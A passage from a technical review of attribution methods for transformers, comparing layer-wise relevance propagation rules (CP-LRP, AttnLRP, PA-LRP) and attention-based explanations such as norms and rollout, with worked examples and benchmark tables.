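| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

The heatmaps look plausible even where their scores sum to a total far from the model's output. On Swin-B, AttnLRP located the object more often than HiLRP, although its scores summed to three times the output. The location test is also easy on these images because the objects are large and central. A fixed blob in the middle of the image does about as well as the best methods.

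HiLRP's own totals are far from exact, and on EfficientViT-B1 it assigns only 13% of the output to the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues say the loss comes from their rule for convolutions and the first layer, which favours positive weights to make the heatmap less noisy. On EfficientViT-B2, changing how strongly the rule favours positive weights changes the total as well as the heatmap's appearance, and the theory doesn't determine the right setting.

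They also compared the methods with Shapley values for segments of 50 images. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with these values was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM, a popular method based on the last convolutional layer. On Swin-T, the two methods were nearly tied, at 0.53 and 0.52.

HiLRP did worst on MobileViT-v2, which normalizes over the whole image, so every location depends on every other. Nishankar and colleagues tried holding the mean constant in this layer as well, but this made the heatmaps less accurate without bringing the total closer to the output.

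## Sending relevance through the softmax to queries and keys

CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the queries and keys that determine an attention head's weights. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP propagates relevance from the attention weights back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Both methods treat LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, so they differ only in how they handle attention and, in models that have them, gated MLPs and similar layers.

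### Three steps through one head

The backward pass starts at the product of attention weights and values, where the equal-split rule gives half of the relevance of each term $a_j v_j$ to the weight and half to the value. (The formulas here cover one attending position, so the weights and scores need only the index of the token it reads from.)

The softmax comes next. Achtibat and colleagues replace it with its linear approximation at the actual scores. Raising the score $z_j$ changes the weight $a_m$ at the rate $a_m(\delta_{jm} - a_j)$, where $\delta_{jm}$ is 1 if $j = m$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying these rates by the score, and by the relevance per unit of each weight, gives the rule

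$$R(z_j) = z_j\Big(R(a_j) - a_j \sum_m R(a_m)\Big)$$

The bracket compares the relevance of token $j$'s weight with the share it would have if relevance were divided in proportion to the attention weights. A token with a positive score gains relevance if its weight contributed more to the output than its size would suggest.

Each score is a sum of products of query and key entries, so the third step applies the epsilon rule and the equal-split rule again. Half of the score's relevance goes to the query and half to the key.

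The two-token head from the previous section had tokens 2 and 0, scores of 1.10 and 0, attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and an output of 1.5. Suppose its query also depends on the input.

1. The first token supplies the whole output, so its weight and its value receive 0.75 each. The second token's value is zero, so its weight and value receive nothing.
2. The first score receives $1.10 \cdot (0.75 - 0.75 \cdot 0.75) \approx 0.21$. The second score is zero and receives nothing.
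3. The query and the first token's key receive about 0.10 each.

| Destination | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Value of the first token | 0.75 |
| Key of the first token | 0.10 |
| Query | 0.10 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 0.54 |
| Total | 1.50 |

Gradient × Input gave the key and the query 0.41 each in this head. AttnLRP gives each a quarter of that because it halves their relevance at two products. It halves the value's relevance only once. The same proportions hold in every head if $\varepsilon$ is negligible, so ordinary Gradient × Input code produces AttnLRP's attention scores if the gradients are halved at both products.

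The query's score has the right sign but is too small, since the query raises the output from 1 to 1.5. If the head multiplies each token by −0.55 instead, attention lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and AttnLRP gives the query and the key −0.10 each. CP-LRP gives them zero in both cases. Both methods miss the second token's effect on attention, because that token's value and score are both zero.

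### The relevance that the softmax absorbs

If all the scores are zero, the softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ tokens. Achtibat and colleagues compare this to the bias in a linear layer, which also produces output when the layer's input is zero, and argue that the constant term of the approximation should keep its share of the relevance. A matrix product outputs zero when its inputs are zero, so they allow no such term there.

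In the two-token head, scores of zero would give the first token a weight of 0.5, two thirds of its actual weight. By this method, two thirds of the weight's relevance (0.50) goes to the default and the remaining 0.25 to the scores. The linear approximation gives similar values, 0.54 and 0.21.

The problem becomes much worse when attention concentrates on one token. With a score of 5, the first token has a weight of 0.993 and the head outputs 1.99. A query of zero would reduce this output to 1, so the query now accounts for half of it. But the softmax is nearly flat at this point, so AttnLRP gives the query and the key less than 0.02 each. Heads with the most concentrated attention therefore pass the least relevance to the queries and keys that produce it. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation and note that relevance can still reach the input through the values.

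AttnLRP has another problem when attention is spread evenly. If all the attention scores are zero, the head only averages its values, which is a linear operation, yet AttnLRP still sends half of the relevance to the attention weights, where the softmax absorbs all of it. Suppose word A adds 3 to a model's output through a residual connection and word B adds 4 through such a head. Setting B's value to zero lowers the output by 4. CP-LRP assigns A and B relevances of 3 and 4, but AttnLRP assigns them 3 and 2, which ranks them in the wrong order.

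AttnLRP's scores thus do not add up to the output. The method conserves relevance only if we count the relevance that the constants absorb. Achtibat and colleagues count it, following Bach and colleagues, who treated a bias as one more neuron. In our example, the words' scores add up to only 0.96 of the 1.5 units. HiLRP uses CP-LRP's attention rule by default because the same loss occurs in whole networks.

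Later papers often leave out this qualification. You et al. write that AttnLRP's rules conserve relevance locally. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) present software that applies LRP to each basic operation instead of to whole layers, so that new architectures need no new code. They reuse the same softmax rule and state that each operation conserves relevance. This is true of the matrix products, but not of the softmax unless its constant counts as an input.

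### Why forcing the total can make scores explode

Three earlier adaptations of LRP to transformers passed relevance through the softmax without loss, but Achtibat and colleagues found that all three can become numerically unstable. Chefer and colleagues (2021) applied the identity rule from each weight to its score. Ding and colleagues (2017) didn't discuss the softmax, but they skipped activation functions in general, so Achtibat and colleagues assume they applied the identity rule to the softmax too. Voita and colleagues (2021) used the linear approximation but divided the constant's relevance equally among the scores.

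Both approaches can give relevance to a score that is close to zero. Suppose a score of 0.001 is the sum of two terms, 1 and −0.999, and the identity rule hands it a relevance of 0.1. The epsilon rule then divides by the score:

$$\frac{1}{0.001}\cdot 0.1 = 100, \qquad \frac{-0.999}{0.001}\cdot 0.1 = -99.9$$

The total is still 0.1, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem, but the query and key entries now carry relevance a thousand times larger than what arrived. Further layers can amplify it again. AttnLRP's softmax rule multiplies by the score first, which cancels the later division.

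Achtibat and colleagues show the effect on LLaMA 2-7b with a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922. With AttnLRP or CP-LRP, the words' relevance lay between −4 and 4. With the identity rule, or when the constant's relevance was divided equally, it ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$ and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

A third way to make the terms add up to the required total is to drop the constant and rescale the remaining terms, but this can reverse their signs. In the head that multiplies tokens by −0.55, the first weight has a relevance of 0.25, but the linear term for its score is negative. Rescaling that term to match 0.25 makes it positive, so the query and key would be credited with raising an output that they lowered.

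These older methods also mishandled matrix products. Ding et al. and Voita et al. applied a rule for linear layers to each factor in turn, which doubles the total relevance. Chefer et al. corrected this by rescaling afterwards.

### The 2024 results

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods with the $\Delta A$ score from the first section, the gap between the results of removing the least relevant inputs first and removing the most relevant first. They used 4,000 texts for each language task and 3,200 images, and replaced removed inputs with zeros. For IMDB, LLaMA 2-7b classified film reviews through an added linear layer. For Wikipedia, it predicted the next word after 512 tokens of an article. ViT-B-16, ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 are vision transformers of different sizes.

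| Method | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | not tested | not tested | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

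AttnLRP had the best result in every column, but the attention rules explain only part of its lead on LLaMA 2. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced only the attention rules in CP-LRP, the score rose from 1.72 to 2.09 on IMDB and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia. The rest of the gain, about half the total on each dataset, came from a different rule for the gated MLPs.

Achtibat and colleagues describe Flan-T5-XL as having no gated MLPs, so its results depend on attention alone. They asked it questions about short passages and checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer, which was 94% of the time for AttnLRP and 91% for CP-LRP. This test assumes that the model relies only on the answer's own words, which they acknowledge isn't quite true.

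The vision results depend much more on the rule for linear layers. Gradients in deep vision transformers are noisy, so AttnLRP uses the gamma rule there, which gives extra weight to terms with the same sign as the layer's output:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{t_{ij} + \gamma\, t_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k \big(t_{kj} + \gamma\, t_{kj}^{+}\big)}\,R_j \qquad \text{if the output of unit } j \text{ is positive}$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is the term that input $i$ adds to unit $j$, and $t_{ij}^{+}$ is the same term with negative values replaced by zero. For a negative output, the rule boosts the negative terms instead. Giving CP-LRP the same rule raised its score on ViT-B-16 from 2.53 to 6.06, and sending relevance through the attention weights added only 0.13 more. On ViT-L-32, the methods differed by about as much as the uncertainty of the averages. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in standard vision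 transformers when speed matters, and they caution that $\gamma$ needs tuning for each model.

AttnLRP can also score the neurons inside a network, including those in the query and key layers, to which CP-LRP assigns no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated neuron scoring on Phi-1.5, a small language model, which completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the neurons that AttnLRP scored highest responds to texts about cold places. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron related to sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. But both neurons are in the MLPs, where CP-LRP can also score them, so the demonstration doesn't show that AttnLRP's attention rules were needed to find them.

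The documentation for LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), the group's software library, still describes AttnLRP as better than gradient, decomposition and perturbation methods in general. Later comparisons with CP-LRP don't support such a broad claim.

### A different result on BERT

You et al. suspected that the softmax rule introduces more error than it removes. They tested both methods on BERT-base, an older language model with 12 layers, using SST (single sentences from film reviews) and IMDB. For each text, they correlated the attribution scores with LOO scores for single tokens. They also computed deletion curves.

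| Dataset | Method | Correlation with LOO | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST | Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SST | LOO | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
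| IMDB | Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| IMDB | LOO | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with LOO much better on the single sentences, but the methods did about equally well on the full reviews. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features. In the deletion tests on SST, AttnLRP was better at finding the words that mattered most and CP-LRP at finding those that mattered least, with AttnLRP slightly ahead overall. On IMDB, CP-LRP did better.

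You et al. name two ways the softmax rule could fail. One is the default behaviour described above, in which equal attention reflects no evidence from the input. They write that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs. However, AttnLRP's rule assigns no relevance to scores of zero, so where scores are zero, the relevance disappears instead.

The other is the linear approximation, which can fail badly when scores are large but similar. Suppose two tokens have values of 2 and 0 and scores of 20 each, so the head outputs 1. The softmax rule gives the two scores relevances of 5 and −5, and each key receives half of its score's relevance. But setting the first key to zero lowers the output by only 1, and setting the second to zero raises it by 1. Doubling the scores would double the relevances but leave these effects unchanged.

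To locate the problem, You et al. switched individual layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's. The "difference" columns use the same deletion measure as the previous table.

| Layers using CP-LRP | SST: correlation | SST: difference | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 10–12 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 6.72 |
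| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| 1–8 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 6.33 |

On SST, nearly all of the improvement in correlation came from layers 7 to 12, and the best single layer to switch was layer 10. You and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule does most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results don't fit this conclusion well. Switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation with LOO to 0.20, although it improved the deletion result.

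The deletion results on SST vary so much between neighbouring rows that the 0.04 gap between the two methods means little. Switching layer 1 in addition to layers 2 to 12 reduced the difference from 0.98 to 0.79, but switching layer 1 alone increased it from 0.83 to 0.87.

The experiment also changes two things at once, because switching a layer to CP-LRP both removes the path through the softmax and returns the other half of the relevance to the values. You et al. note that the gap between the methods reflects both changes. They also observed flatter attention in several of the middle and later layers, where AttnLRP would lose about half of a head's relevance without justification. The improvement might therefore come mainly from restoring the values' share. A version that holds the attention weights constant but leaves the values with only half of the relevance could separate the two explanations.

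You et al. acknowledge that they tested only BERT and a small linear-attention network, did not compare other LRP rules, and hid tokens in a way that may produce inputs unlike the training data. They don't offer a replacement for the softmax rule.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The results disagree partly because the tests measure different things. Correlation with LOO depends on the sizes of the scores and the effect of removing each token alone, while a deletion curve depends on the order of the scores and the effect of removing many tokens together. LOO had a worse deletion result than either LRP method on both BERT datasets, so closer agreement with LOO does not imply a better deletion order. On IMDB, You and colleagues also computed the deletion curves for blocks of 16 tokens but the correlations for single tokens, which makes the two harder to compare.

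The experiments also remove tokens differently. Achtibat et al. set a token's embedding to zero but kept its position in the text, so other tokens could still attend to it. You et al. used the attention mask, which blocks attention to the token and makes the softmax divide that attention among the others. You et al. also scaled each map to sum to 1, as in their MNIST test. This scaling can reverse signs, which could lower either method's average correlation.

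The models also differ. Half of AttnLRP's lead on LLaMA 2 came from gated MLPs, which BERT doesn't have. This reduces the conflict between the two papers' IMDB results but doesn't remove it, because the attention rules alone helped on LLaMA 2 and hurt the deletion result on BERT.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026) compares three models on the same test. Two are language models adapted to read a cell as a list of gene names, ordered by how active each gene is. The third, scGPT, reads the genes together with their activity levels. The scores are $\Delta A$ for predictions of a cell's type, so higher is better.

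| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

AttnLRP's rules did better on two models, by 7% and 4%, and CP-LRP's did better on the third, by 15%. Both outperformed the gradient methods on all three models, though they outperformed IG only narrowly on Pythia. The researchers then used the better rule for each model. This is a sensible way to choose, but the winning score is then no longer independent evidence for the chosen rule.

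They also swapped the rules in a model that predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered. The two gene rankings had a correlation of 0.999 for a cell's own genes and 0.946 when they included genes from other cells. Two methods that disagree in theory can therefore produce almost the same ranking. But the rule changed only in the part of the model that combines information across cells, so this result doesn't show that the choice of rule is unimportant in a large language model.

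### Rotary position encoding as another product

The rotation of queries and keys that many language models use to encode word order is called rotary position encoding. Let $P_i$ be the rotation for position $i$. The score becomes

$$z_{ij} = \frac{(P_i q_i)\cdot(P_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

so two rotations now multiply the query and the key. Only the difference between the positions matters. If the query and the key are both $(1, 0)$ and each step rotates by 60 degrees, their product is 1 at the same position, 0.5 one step apart and −1 three steps apart.

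The rotation depends on a word's position, not on the word itself, so CP-LRP and AttnLRP can treat it as a fixed weight that needs no relevance. It receives relevance only if position counts as an input. *Revisiting LRP* makes this change with its method PA-LRP, which treats each input as a pair of a word and its position, with a separate entry for the position in every layer.

PA-LRP builds on AttnLRP and applies the equal-split rule once more, so that half of the relevance of each rotated query and key goes to its rotation. In the two-token head, where the query and the key received 0.10 each, each rotation would receive about 0.05. A word's final score is the sum of only the positive entries of its embedding and of its positions in all layers.

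Models that add a position vector to each word's embedding don't need a product rule, because the epsilon rule can divide relevance among the terms of a sum. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers that work this way, positions received between 9% and 22% of the relevance, depending on the model's size. Methods that report only the image patches' share leave out this relevance.

The theoretical case for PA-LRP has two gaps. First, its proof of conservation assumes that the underlying LRP rules conserve relevance, but AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve it for the inputs, and dropping the negative entries changes the total again. Second, the proof meant to show that older methods miss the effect of position leaves out the softmax. It uses a head in which every token has the same constant value and only position affects the attention scores, and shows that LRP gives every token zero relevance.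 With the softmax, the attention weights would add up to 1, so the output would always equal the constant and zero would be the right score.

The experiments still found improvements over AttnLRP. The table shows tests that add words to an empty text, starting with the most relevant. "Activation" measures the model's support for its prediction, and "error" is the squared difference from the output on the full text. "Positions only" leaves out the relevance of the embeddings.

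| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, IMDB | Activation (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, IMDB | Error (lower is better) | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, IMDB | Error | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice | Error | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next word | Error | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The improvement is modest except on Tiny-LLaMA. *Revisiting LRP* reports a gain of 51% there, but that figure matches the positions-only version, and PA-LRP's gain is 39%. When the test removed words instead of adding them, PA-LRP's error on Tiny-LLaMA was slightly higher than AttnLRP's. On images, PA-LRP matched the outlines of objects better at all three sizes of DeiT. But on the smallest, removing the patches PA-LRP ranked highest did less damage than removing those AttnLRP ranked highest.

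The positions-only scores do almost as well as the full method, but not necessarily because position carries much of the information. A rotation's relevance is half of what its query or key received, and that amount depends on the words as well as their positions. The positions-only score is therefore close to a measure of how much relevance each word's query and key received in every layer, which AttnLRP also computes as it propagates relevance back to the input.

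The gain may come from how PA-LRP collects these amounts. Without separate entries for each layer and the exclusion of negative contributions, PA-LRP's activation result on LLaMA 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Applying the same layer-by-layer collection to AttnLRP's query and key scores, without a rule for the rotation, would show how much of the improvement is due to position.

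## Attention weights as an explanation

The softmax in an attention layer gives each token a weight during the forward pass, so using these weights as an explanation doesn't require a backward pass with a rule for every layer, as relevance propagation does. Many researchers have displayed the weights over a text as a heatmap of word importance.

But an attention weight is only one factor of the product $a_{ij}v_j$. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with a value of 0.01 and a weight of 0.1 to a token with a value of 5. Its output is

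$$0.9 \cdot 0.01 + 0.1 \cdot 5 = 0.009 + 0.5 = 0.509$$

A heatmap of the weights would make the first token look nine times as important as the second, although the second supplies 98% of the output. The first token's main effect is to lower the output, which would rise to 5 without it because all the attention would go to the second token. The heatmap doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the output.

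### Different weights, same prediction

The dispute over attention heatmaps began with recurrent networks. In these models, a bidirectional LSTM produces a vector $h_t$ for each word, and a single attention layer combines the vectors into a prediction:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights $\alpha_t$ explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

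They compared the attention weights with LOO and with gradient scores (in effect, the absolute value of Gradient × Input with the attention weights held constant). The table shows their agreement as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from −1 to 1. Entries with two numbers give one for each class. The averaging model replaces the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately.

| Task | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: LOO | Averaging model: gradient |
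|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the weak agreement. Each $h_t$ can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on position $t$ can also apply to information from other words. They acknowledge that LOO and gradients are not ground truth, and that a long tail of unimportant words can lower a rank correlation. But LOO and gradients usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

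For the other test, they kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Shuffling them changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006, and an alternative set that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, where a few telltale words mattered and changing the weights changed the prediction.

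A small example shows why alternative weights are easy to find. With two classes, the prediction depends on one number, $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$. Suppose three words have $s_t$ values of 4, 0 and 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The two sets highlight different words. If the network used the first set, the first word's vector supplied the entire total, even though the second set would have given the same result. The test therefore shows that a prediction doesn't determine the weights, but it doesn't rule out that the actual weights helped produce the prediction.

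### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so very many different sets of weights can give the same weighted sum.

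Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by setting all the weights equal and retraining. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets, since altering weights that a model barely needs reveals little. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied considerably between these models, which makes the large differences Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

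They then trained a complete adversary, a model $a$ that imitates the predictions of a base model $b$ while using different attention weights. It minimizes

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours different weights. On film reviews, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the base model's 0.902. Its weights differed from the base model's by an average of 0.405 on a scale where 0 means identical and about 0.69 means no overlap. Very different weights can therefore come from a real trained model, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that Jain and Wallace's method exaggerates how easily this happens.

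Finally, they gave each model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Word network, equal weights | Word network, LSTM's weights | Word network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
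| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on every dataset, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB, but the adversary itself predicted well with them, presumably because its LSTM had moved information between positions. The word network's results show which weights mark informative words, but not which weights correctly describe the model they came from. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but they advise caution for anyone looking for the one faithful explanation.

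Both papers' strongest results come from two-class tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), but the method failed to produce different attention weights for these tasks.

Neither paper tested transformers, but the problem of mixed information also applies to them, since every layer after the first attends to vectors that already combine several tokens. Transformers also have many heads per layer and residual connections that carry information past the attention heads. A single set of weights therefore describes a much smaller part of the computation than it does in Jain and Wallace's models.

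*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that a language model produced different outcomes with nearly the same attention, the reverse of Jain and Wallace's result. The study instructed the model not to use a certain word, then compared the cases where it avoided the word with those where it didn't. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These are averages over heads and layers, so individual heads may still have differed.

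### Including the value vector

The simplest way to bring back the missing factor is to measure the whole product. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value and $W_O$ maps it back into the model's main vector. They score token $j$ by the length (norm) of its term, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. In the opening example, this gives 0.009 and 0.5.

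They applied this score to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, received very large attention weights, as did commas and periods, but these tokens contributed little by the norm-based score. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for the separator, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector's length and 0.06 with its attention weight.

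Researchers now call tokens that draw heavy attention but pass on little information attention sinks. In language models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head must assign weight to some token even when it has nothing useful to add. Clark and colleagues (2019) proposed this explanation for BERT's separator token, and Kobayashi and colleagues' results support it. A large weight on a sink can therefore mean that the head is contributing almost nothing.

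The sink still matters because it keeps attention away from other tokens. In the opening example, removing the first token raises the output by about 4.5. The norm-based score and CP-LRP both miss this effect. AttnLRP can detect it. If the attention scores are 2.2 and 0, it gives the sink's key a relevance of −0.25, which has the right sign but is much smaller than the effect of removing the token.

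Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German–English translation model to test whether attention matches words with their translations. With the best layer for each method, the norm-based score had an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for the weights alone. An established word-matching program, fast_align, had 28.4%. Both attention methods matched German words with the English word the model had just read. Matching them with the word it was about to produce raised the error rates to 41.4% for norms and 47.7% for weights. These tests measure agreement with human translators' word pairs, which is useful evidence but doesn't establish what the model relied on.

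### Following attention through the layers

Norms correct a single head, but they don't trace information back to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout for this purpose. It averages the attention matrix $A^l$ over the heads in each layer $l$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

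$$\hat A^l = \tfrac12 A^l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^L\,\hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^1$$

Entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input token $j$ reaches position $i$ in the last layer. Each path through the network contributes the product of its weights, and the matrix product adds up these contributions. The method ignores values and MLPs and assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. In the opening example, if the second token is attending, rollout assigns 0.45 to the first token and 0.55 to the second, whatever their values.

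Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, raw attention did better, at 0.69 compared with 0.32 for rollout. On a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews, neither method correlated well with gradients in the last layer (0.09 and 0.13).

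They also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from one position to another. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 counts as 0.4 instead of 0.2. Flow matched word-replacement results about as well as rollout did, and matched gradients slightly better (0.61 compared with 0.54). But its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, whereas rollout's grows with the square.

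Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour early tokens in models that read from left to right. Suppose there are two tokens and the second always attends equally to both. With the residual connection included, each layer gives the second token 25% of the first and 75% of itself. The first token can only attend to itself, so it receives nothing from the second. After 12 layers, rollout attributes $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, of the second token's final representation to the second token and the other 97% to the first.

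### Adding gradients to rollout

Rollout gives the same scores whichever output it is meant to explain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) made the scores specific to one class by combining LRP relevance with gradients in each layer and removing negative contributions. As Achtibat and colleagues recount, Chefer and colleagues later found that dropping the LRP part made the scores more faithful in attention layers that connect two sequences. The simpler version, gradient-weighted rollout, is

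$$\bar A^l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(A^{l,h} \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{l,h}}\Big)^{+}, \qquad R = \big(I + \bar A^L\big)\cdots\big(I + \bar A^1\big)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and the plus sign means that negative entries become zero. The gradient brings the value vector back in. Since $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, the weighted entry is

$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}} = a_{ij}\, v_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}$$

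This is the contribution through the value, with the attention weight held constant. If we are explaining the head's own output, the opening example again gives 0.009 and 0.5. Setting negative entries to zero removes any evidence against the prediction, and the final scores do not add up to the output.

Achtibat and colleagues tested both kinds of rollout alongside CP-LRP and AttnLRP. The first three columns show the deletion score $\Delta A$. The last two are for questions about short passages. They show how often the top-scoring token was in the answer and how well the tokens with positive scores overlapped with the answer (1 is a perfect match).

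| Method | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | LLaMA 2, IMDB | ViT-B-16 | Flan-T5-XL: top token | Flan-T5-XL: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.08 |
| Rollout | −3.49 | −0.64 | 1.31 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 9.79 | 1.61 | 2.60 | 94% | 0.53 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 7.85 | 1.72 | 2.53 | 91% | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 6.19 | 94% | 0.84 |

Plain rollout did worse than a random ranking on LLaMA 2. Removing the tokens it ranked lowest damaged the prediction more than removing those it ranked highest. The bias towards early tokens may partly explain this. Rollout did better than random on ViT-B-16, which doesn't have this bias because every patch can attend to every other.

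Gradient-weighted rollout beat CP-LRP on Wikipedia and nearly matched AttnLRP, so it is a strong baseline for ranking tokens. Its weakness is its low overlap score, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to background noise, with small positive scores spread over tokens outside the answer.

The bias towards early tokens can't explain rollout's results on BERT, which attends in both directions. You and colleagues found that rollout's correlation with LOO was only 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB, while CP-LRP reached 0.52 and 0.26. One cause may be that rollout has no negative scores. A word that lowers the output has a negative LOO score, but rollout can only give it a small positive one. Rollout did relatively better in the deletion tests, where its difference between the two removal orders was 0.35 on SST and 1.47 on IMDB, well below both LRP methods but above IG.

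### ALTI

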